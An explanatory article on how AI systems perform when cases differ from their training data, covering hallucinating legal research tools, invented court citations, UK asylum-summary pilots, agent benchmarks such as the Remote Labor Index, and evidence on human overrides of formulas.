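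Changed law accounts for only about a tenth of each system's errors. The study also included 30 questions from Supreme Court cases decided between 2000 and 2019, partly to test whether the tools' answers reflected the law after a ruling. Counting every error on those questions as well raises the share to between 18% and 30%. The true share could be higher, because overruled cases also appeared in answers to other questions, or lower, because some errors on these questions had other causes.

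Magesh and colleagues also classified the errors by cause, and an error could have several. Reasoning mistakes contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from AI-Assisted Research, often when the search results looked relevant. One answer stated the opposite of a Supreme Court ruling on the repayment of fraudulent loans. A model that reverses a holding, the point a court decided, would probably do so however familiar the case was. The most common cause for Lexis+ AI was a poor search, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. Authorities that did not apply, including overruled ones and ones from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38%.

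### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not cover AI-Assisted Research. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had compared an executive's claim about AI-Assisted Research with tests of Ask Practical Law AI. Both criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down the team's requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. It then granted access, and the team found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

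LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate, but gave no figure. It said it had released an improved version in late April, after the test. It also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", explaining that a link lets the user open and review the source. That promise covers only whether the source exists, and both *Arturo D.* and *Reynolds* do. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which a source must support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings.

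Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, objected in a post for Thomson Reuters that the study had included types of question the company saw very rarely or never. He put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90% in the company's own tests, which used questions like those customers ask. His argument was that the study's error rate would not carry over to actual use, because the mix of cases was different.

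He was partly right. Few lawyers would pay for a research tool to ask who wrote a certain opinion, and AI-Assisted Research did very badly on such questions. Leaving out the 30 questions about facts of a case, and 20 about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, raises its accuracy from 42% to 53%. But changing the mix of questions cannot raise it to 90%, because the tool scored above 70% on only one of the study's 15 groups of questions, a pair about the fictional judge. The rest of the gap must come from harder questions within each group, stricter grading, or both.

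Magesh and colleagues wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and chose difficult questions because those are the ones that need research. They did not claim to have measured the error rate in ordinary use, and only the vendors know what customers ask.

### Tests of newer tools

These products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August.

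In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR* (2025), which compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 American legal research questions. A law firm supplied the lawyers, who answered without generative AI. An answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements. According to a press release from Alexi, its tool scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products finished within four points of one another.

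This result counts against the idea that legal questions are beyond such systems. Lawyers also got about 30% of a broad mix of questions wrong, so a 20% error rate alone does not show that a tool is brittle. The overall scores do not show how the lawyers or the tool did on recently changed law, where an experienced lawyer might have more of an advantage.

The tools in the Vals test were also a selective sample. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. At least one large vendor took the test and then asked to keep its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published results may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

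A public defenders' office in New Jersey got worse results from NotebookLM, a RAG program from Google that was not built for law. Its experienced lawyers gave the program a small set of relevant briefs to search and put 100 queries to it. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that they found problems in 66% of the answers, including wrong references and a failure to deal with legal nuance. The lawyers had chosen the briefs themselves, so an outdated library is not the obvious explanation.

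People without a lawyer may get worse answers than any of these tests suggest. The tools in the Stanford-led study often corrected false premises, but lawyers had written the questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves use everyday words and rely on popular misconceptions, and that a model may build its answer on their mistakes. It calls this effect plausible but does not measure it. The change in who is asking would be a covariate shift.

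### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at about 712 in late December 2025. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, counts 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

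Some of the growth comes from better searching. If 1,264 of the 2,203 entries date from 2026, then 939 are older, but the database had only about 712 entries at the end of 2025. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database includes only filings that a court noticed and, with some exceptions, only those where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the total cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It does show that people keep signing filings without catching the false citations in them.

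A model can invent a citation on a routine question without any distribution shift. Citations to thousands of judgments follow the same pattern of two names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model learns the pattern well, but a particular page number may appear only a few times in the training text, or never. The model can then produce a convincing citation without having learned the right one. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, GPT-4 named the wrong author for nine of ten randomly chosen opinions. Outsiders cannot check whether an obscure case was in the training data, so they cannot tell whether it was an out-of-distribution input, and the law on the point may not have changed for a century.

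*Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. This also suggests that out-of-date training data is not the main cause, because if it were, newer models should have improved steadily. The comparison does not cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

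### Summaries of asylum interviews

A British asylum caseworker may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more before deciding a claim. The Home Office piloted two tools in 2024 to speed this up. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcript. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in the applicant's country, much as a legal research tool does with judgments. Caseworkers still make the decision, and those who use the search tool have to open the full policy note.

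The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with caseworkers who did not:

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
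| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, which would otherwise have reached caseworkers. The reported benefits therefore apply to summaries that specialists had already checked, and the evaluation does not give the time spent on checking. The saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that caseworkers without a summary spent about 72 minutes on the transcript. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to check a summary against the transcript, the department would lose time overall.

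Even after this screening, 23% of users (about six of the 26 who responded) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they gave the right amount of information. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which some caseworkers said reduced the time they saved. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. Users had more trust in the search tool, which gave references, and 79% were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately.

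The Home Office tried to measure the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from each group, and a similar proportion of decisions passed. They did not trace any of the failures to the summaries. But the evaluation gives neither the sample sizes nor the proportions. If the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot, and 90% of decisions in both groups had passed, the margin of error on the difference would still be about seven percentage points in either direction. A smaller sample could miss an even larger fall in quality. The review also covered only cases in which the specialists had already removed the bad summaries.

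### Whether unusual claims caused the faulty summaries

A summary can go wrong because the model makes mistakes with any long document, or because this transcript is unlike the text it learned from. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that interviews with people whose first language is not English carry an extra risk of error. The argument is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. The Home Office has not published fault rates by language, length of interview or type of claim, so the faulty 9% of summaries could be spread evenly or concentrated among a few groups. Comparing fault rates on straightforward and unusual transcripts of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

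The search tool is more clearly exposed to concept drift. If a government falls, advice that was right last month may be wrong for the same applicant today. The tool can handle this only if officials update the policy notes and the search finds the new version. A caseworker who relies on an outdated note would make the same mistake without any AI.

Wider use could also change the mix of cases. The Home Office chose the pilot offices because they were available, and it warns that they may not be typical. An office that handles other nationalities or more complicated claims could have a different fault rate. The evaluation found similar outcomes for the groups it could compare, but the summary pilot was too small to compare every group, and the Home Office recommended continued monitoring.

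### What happened to the tools after the pilots

It is not entirely clear how widely caseworkers now use the tools. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament from March, still described both as piloted. An Open Rights Group web page reports that the search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for a university event, describes both tools as "now entering the asylum process". When asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring their early use, Norris stressed that caseworkers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim.

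Critics doubt that this separation is enough. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that both tools create new text for the caseworker to consider, as well as organising the existing evidence, and that applicants might be able to challenge decisions on this basis. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that Foxglove, another campaign group, asked the Home Office to pause the summary tool and requested its equality impact assessment, which the department declined to release. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (June 2026) called for published findings, independent review and full guidance for caseworkers. According to SOAS, the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools on their claims, so applicants who are unaware of a summary have no reason to ask whether it is accurate.

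## Whole projects given to AI agents

The Home Office tools give a caseworker a summary or a search result, and the caseworker does the rest of the job. An AI agent attempts the whole job. It receives a brief and some files, works with software, and returns a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or an architect's drawing. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, and by November 2026 the figure was 41%. Many of the early failures had more ordinary causes than unfamiliar work, although the low scores looked like strong evidence that learned systems fail on such work.

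### How an agent works through a project

An agent is a language model in a loop with software tools. The model receives the brief and generates a command, for instance to open a spreadsheet. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the work is finished, or until the time or money runs out. Some agents use only typed commands. Others also operate desktop programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot to show what changed.

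An agent partly creates the cases it meets, because each result becomes part of its next input. If it pastes euro prices into a spreadsheet kept in pounds, every later step starts from a spreadsheet that mixes currencies, which may be rare in its training data. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, and any mistake spoils the result. The agent then succeeds 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Agents therefore depend heavily on checking their own work, which for a drawing or video includes looking at it.

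Projects also differ in work openness, which is how much of the relevant information and rules someone has to discover during the task. It is narrower than open-ended professional judgement, since a brief can supply every fact and still leave the standard of success unclear. For a plan to move 40 people to another floor, openness is low if the brief includes the floor plan, the budget and the fire regulations. It is higher if the agent has to find out that the payroll team needs a room that locks and that the landlord forbids drilling.

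### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The researchers, mainly from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, found most of the projects through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They collected the briefs, input files and finished work. The projects had taken the professionals a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

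Each agent got the brief and the files but no contact with the client. Its prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." Trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators voted on each project, and their agreement rate was 94.4%.

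The test covers much less office work than its name suggests. Its seven largest categories include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Only about a third of the categories that Mazeika and colleagues list are ordinary office work, such as data entry, market research and contract law. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work because it involves personal data. The score is therefore not a reliable estimate of what an agent could do for an office that mainly writes reports.

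The first results ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. The table shows how the scores have risen since, with the number of projects calculated from each percentage:

| Model or agent | Reported | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
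| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the ranking of 10 November. The July score for Fable 5 also appears as 16.1%, or 35 successes in 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only those 218 when the US government restricted access to the model. The published ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists 15.8%, or 38 out of 240, so the model probably succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

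With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from chance alone. Its lead is far larger than that, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart. The 2025 scores may have been slightly too low. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no agent wrongly rejected, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, Manus's true score would have been about 8%.

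### Why the first agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four groups. An agent's work could have faults in more than one group.

| Fault | Share of agents' deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some agents returned an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed between views, or a floor plan that did not match the client's sketch. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had faulty files, depending on how much the two groups overlap. In many of these cases, someone with no training in design could have seen the problem by opening the file.

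None of the four groups of failures involves misunderstanding a client or failing to discover a rule. The test was unlikely to produce many such failures, because the team had removed projects with incomplete briefs or files. Work openness was therefore low, but the agents still scored very poorly. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means inspecting something visual or interactive.

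The table may leave out subtler failures of judgement. Evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, so if a file was corrupt, they may not have recorded a bad design decision in the same project. "Poor quality" could also include work by an agent that misjudged what a client would accept.

The professionals had completed every project, so the agents did worse than competent people. This does not show that the agents fail because a case is unfamiliar, since an agent that cannot produce even an ordinary floor plan lacks the basic ability. Agents did better at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. This may be because they had more training on such work, or because text and single images are easier for a model to produce and check. Researchers could test these explanations by giving an agent ordinary and unusual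 briefs that require the same software and about the same amount of work. A large drop in performance on the unusual briefs would be evidence of distribution shift.

### Better tools and better models

Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, that the original set-up limited the agents to one hour and gave them little relevant software. Some agents used Linux computers, which do not run programs such as Photoshop. When agents made videos with a separate video generator, the videos had that generator's faults, such as garbled lettering.

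The team later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so weak tools were not the whole problem. In the July tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when needed. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer had no more objections or the budget ran out.

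The reviewer directly addressed the weakness in checking, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved results. But the published scores do not show by how much, because the same round of tests also introduced new models and a longer time limit. If the November tests used the July set-up, the later rise from 15.8% to 41.3% came from the models.

Better results also cost more to produce. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average. The July budget was $50 per attempt for most models and $150 for Fable 5. About five out of six Fable 5 attempts failed, so if each attempt had used its whole budget, an acceptable project would have cost about $950. The professionals charged $633 on average. Fable 5's true cost was probably below $950, since the team chose a limit that most projects would not reach, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which attempts were acceptable.

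### The automated judge

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The team set the judge's threshold using four earlier systems, with a combined success rate of 3.3%. On those systems, the judge accepted about the right number of projects. On newer models it accepted far too many:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
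|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A change in the base rate cannot account for this. Let p be the share of projects that deserve acceptance, t the share of good work that the judge accepts and f the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

judge's acceptance rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If the judge accepts the same shares of good and bad projects as before, a rise of five percentage points in the share of good projects can raise the acceptance rate by at most five points. The rate for Opus 4.8 should therefore have been no more than about 8.3%. It was 18.8%, so the judge had become worse at rejecting bad work. Even if it accepted every good project from Opus 4.8, it must also have accepted at least 11% of the bad ones. It could not have accepted much more than 3% of the bad projects from the earlier systems.

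The judge's higher error rate is a clearer example of distribution shift than most of the agents' own failures, because its cases had changed and human evaluators handled the same cases better. A likely reason for the increase is that newer models produce work that looks more finished than it is. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch this. An agent that cannot do so reliably lacks the information it needs to judge the work, and an attractive picture is weaker evidence of good work than it used to be.

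The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. A company could therefore use a similar judge to compare two agents, but not to decide how much of their work can go to clients unchecked.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other tests gave very different impressions of agents' abilities in early 2026. GDPval, from OpenAI, consists of 1,320 tasks that experts from 44 occupations wrote, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. APEX-Agents, from the recruitment and data company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The comparison by Brand and Burnham dates from February 2026:

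| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much that is irrelevant |
| Usual product | Drawings, videos, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
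| Judge | Experts, who compare with human work | Experts, who compare with human work | AI, with a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The pattern depends partly on how fully the task is specified. In APEX-Agents, an agent has to pick the relevant documents out of folders that also contain duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. The work is therefore less fully specified than in GDPval, and the best score was much lower. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply the necessary information, so specification cannot explain the difference between their results. The kind of product is a better explanation, because agents can write and check a memo much more easily than they can animate a pair of earbuds.

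The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Mercor used language models to rewrite tasks to make them harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index left out much of the writing that models do well. GDPval removed only tasks that looked too simple.

The judges apply different standards too. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval is the sum of the 60% of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work and the 14% on which they saw no difference. An expert can prefer one of two documents without thinking either is ready for a client, while the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. APEX-Agents uses an AI judge, but this is less worrying than it would be for freelance projects, because checking a short answer for particular facts is easier than inspecting a 3D model.

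Brand and Burnham conclude that the tasks in all three tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent gets one set of instructions and returns one set of files. It does not negotiate the goal, receive comments on a draft or need to know its employer's unwritten policies. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that agents can take over whole jobs.

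The February scores are now well out of date. OpenAI has developed an internal successor to GDPval, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This is progress on OpenAI's own test, but it doesn't show how close the model comes to professional work.

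### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail on another attempt, because a language model's output varies from run to run. AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, therefore poses each question five times. The questions are about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

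The average success rate on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and 91%. It would be 91% if every question were equally hard, since the chance of getting all five attempts right would then be 0.91^5, or about 62.5%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong. An office would prefer the second pattern because it could learn which questions to keep away from the agent, whereas with the first, any answer might be wrong.

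METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates a model's reliability by the length of task it can complete. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take about three hours. METR cautions that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

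The model succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task's length doubles, it would succeed on about 91% of one-hour tasks and reach 95% only on tasks of less than half an hour. If the length at which it succeeds half the time is actually longer than 16 hours, its odds of success fall more slowly with task length, and the length for 95% is even shorter. A model that can sometimes do two days' work may therefore need supervision on a task that takes an hour.

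These lengths do not apply to freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. An agent can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet finish some coding projects in minutes that take a person hours. An office manager therefore cannot use the time a job takes staff to judge whether it suits an agent.

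### Office tasks with more to find out

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) require a model to gather context and use several tools, as an employee would. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against lists of requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, none of which met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

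These two results are compatible because an agent can meet 65% of the requirements without finishing 65% of the tasks. A research plan with a sound question and a good timetable might meet most of its requirements and still be useless because it relies on data nobody can obtain. Some tests account for this in their scoring. IBTimes UK reports that in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, one serious factual mistake, such as citing a nonexistent source, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero.

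The same model, Fable 5.2, produced acceptable work on 41% of the freelance projects and fell short of Epoch's standard. The tasks, the graders and the required standard all differed, so the results don't show whether the greater openness of Epoch's tasks caused the shortfall. A fairer test would give agents the same assignments twice, once with a full brief and once with the background scattered through an office's files. A lower score on the second version would mean that the agents had trouble finding the context, while an unchanged score would mean that they lacked the skill to do the work even with a full brief.

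Business workflows are also still difficult for agents. The highest AutomationBench score reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* is 53.9%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. Fable 5.2's relative lead over Astra was larger on the freelance projects, where Astra completed only about half as many, so the size of a model's lead on one kind of work is a poor guide to its lead on another.

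In a biology exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, showed what Anthropic's report calls "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, separately notes that teams of specialists had significant trouble with the software around the model, which was not necessarily the model's fault. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

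Better software would fix the first kind of problem but not the second. A missing video or a corrupt file would not have been a useful warning sign either, since the model's literature reviews and calculations were strong. It is harder to say whether the poor judgement came from unfamiliar cases. New research ideas are by definition scarce in training data, but a model might also overrate the novelty of ideas in well-known fields. Comparing its ratings with experts' ratings in both familiar and unfamiliar fields would help settle this.

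The researcher Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its launch and wrote about it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He thinks the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. He calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that judgement excludes dealing with other people, and therefore most actual jobs.

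### Whether the limits are temporary

The number of freelance projects AI agents completed successfully rose from 6 to 99 in a little over a year. Anyone who concluded in October 2025 that such projects were permanently beyond AI agents was wrong about a large share of them. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles about every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this is a forecast and that no percentage can keep doubling. At that pace, the score would pass 100% in less than four months.

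Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. The odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 6/234 to 99/141, doubling roughly every 2.6 months. If that continued, the best agent would complete 90% of the projects by about September 2027. But this estimate depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best November score is 21.3%, the odds doubled every 3.7 months, and the projected date for 90% is around the middle of 2028. Both dates also assume that agents will learn to complete the remaining projects as readily as they did the earlier ones, although they still struggle with work in which many files have to fit together, such as construction drawings.

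The Remote Labor Index leaves much of professional work untested because it excludes jobs that depend on talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. These exclusions make the test practical, but they remove most of the situations in which a professional has to find out what the client really needs.

The fast improvement could have two explanations, with different consequences for an office. Models may have become better at unfamiliar work in general, or developers may have trained them on more projects like those in the tests, making that work familiar. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, which prevents models from memorising those briefs, but developers can still train them on similar ones.

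If the first explanation is right, agents should keep improving even on work for which nobody has collected examples. If the second is right, progress will depend on whether developers can obtain realistic tasks and grade the results. They can do that for a logo or a financial model, but it is much harder for a decision about whom to promote or whether to settle a lawsuit, because the outcome may take years to appear and experts may disagree about what would have been best. Developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell which explanation accounts for more of the progress. Testing agents on kinds of project that first appeared after their training ended would provide better evidence, especially if the agents had to work without a complete brief.

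## People checking the model: when overrides help and when they hurt

Most offices that use learned systems let a person reject the output. Enforcement officers in Amsterdam looked at each flagged application before anyone investigated it, British caseworkers still decide asylum claims, and staff who delegate projects to AI agents are supposed to check the results. An override, which is a person's decision to depart from a system's recommendation, can correct an error or introduce one.

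The argument for review is that a person can know a decisive fact that the model lacks, like the professor's broken leg. A loan officer may know that an applicant's only customer went bankrupt last week, which is not in the file. Distribution shift strengthens the argument because it tends to make the model's errors more common. But reviewers can also mistake an unimportant fact for a decisive one, and whether they improve on the model in practice depends on how often they do this.

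### Formulas against experts

Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, also collected evidence against relying on experts. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, the mechanical method had equalled or beaten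 the clinical one in virtually all of the nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, which are made by formula, were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, though a formula is usually cheaper. Even more experienced experts were less accurate than the formula on average. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although one would expect a person to notice things in an interview that a formula misses.

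A formula can be more accurate than a professional simply because it is consistent. Suppose a psychologist and a formula weigh the facts equally well, and both have a typical error of 10 points before counting any inconsistency. If the psychologist's rating of the same file also varies by 5 points from day to day, her typical error rises to √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 points, while the formula's stays at 10.

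People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. An interviewer may be the only one who can notice that a candidate is evasive, but she may still give that impression far too much weight. An office could ask her to record her impression as a rating and use a formula to combine it with the other facts.

This research is less informative about open-ended work, because researchers can compare a formula with an expert only where many similar cases have known outcomes. That leaves out most decisions about whether to settle a lawsuit or whom to promote. A comparison may also make the formula look better than it is if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

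### How many exceptions are worth making

Seeing a formula's answer can improve experts' judgements, but letting them override it can produce worse results than using the formula alone. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. The formula alone classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly without it and 75% when they could see its results. For every 100 cases, their departures from the formula introduced eight more errors than they corrected. Dawes and his colleagues concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions.

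In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right exactly when the model was wrong. Let e be the model's error rate, t the share of its errors that staff override, and f the share of its correct recommendations that they override. Then

change in accuracy = t × e − f × (1 − e)

A good model leaves staff few errors to find and many correct recommendations to spoil. If they catch half of its errors, they can afford to spoil only this many of its correct recommendations before accuracy falls:

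| Model's error rate | Largest affordable share of correct recommendations overridden |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33.3% |

A valid broken-leg exception therefore does not justify frequent overrides. In a hypothetical office, five of 1,000 files contain a decisive fact that the model lacks. Staff correctly override the model on all five, but they also override 50 other recommendations on weaker grounds, such as a bad feeling about an interview. If 20 of those 50 changes are right and 30 are wrong, the office makes five more errors than if it had followed the model every time. Staff will probably still remember the five broken-leg cases as proof that overrides work.

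Overrides that lower accuracy on familiar cases can raise it on unfamiliar ones. If the model's error rate is 5%, staff who correct half of its errors and wrongly override 8% of its correct recommendations lower accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. If unfamiliar cases raise the error rate to 20%, the same staff raise accuracy by 3.6 points. This assumes they handle the new cases as well as the old ones, which is more likely for a redesigned invoice than for an unprecedented recession.

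Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. A child-welfare office that considers a missed case of abuse much worse than a needless visit may accept many wrong overrides to prevent one missed case. That can justify frequently overriding the model to open an investigation, but not to skip one.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies overrides at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

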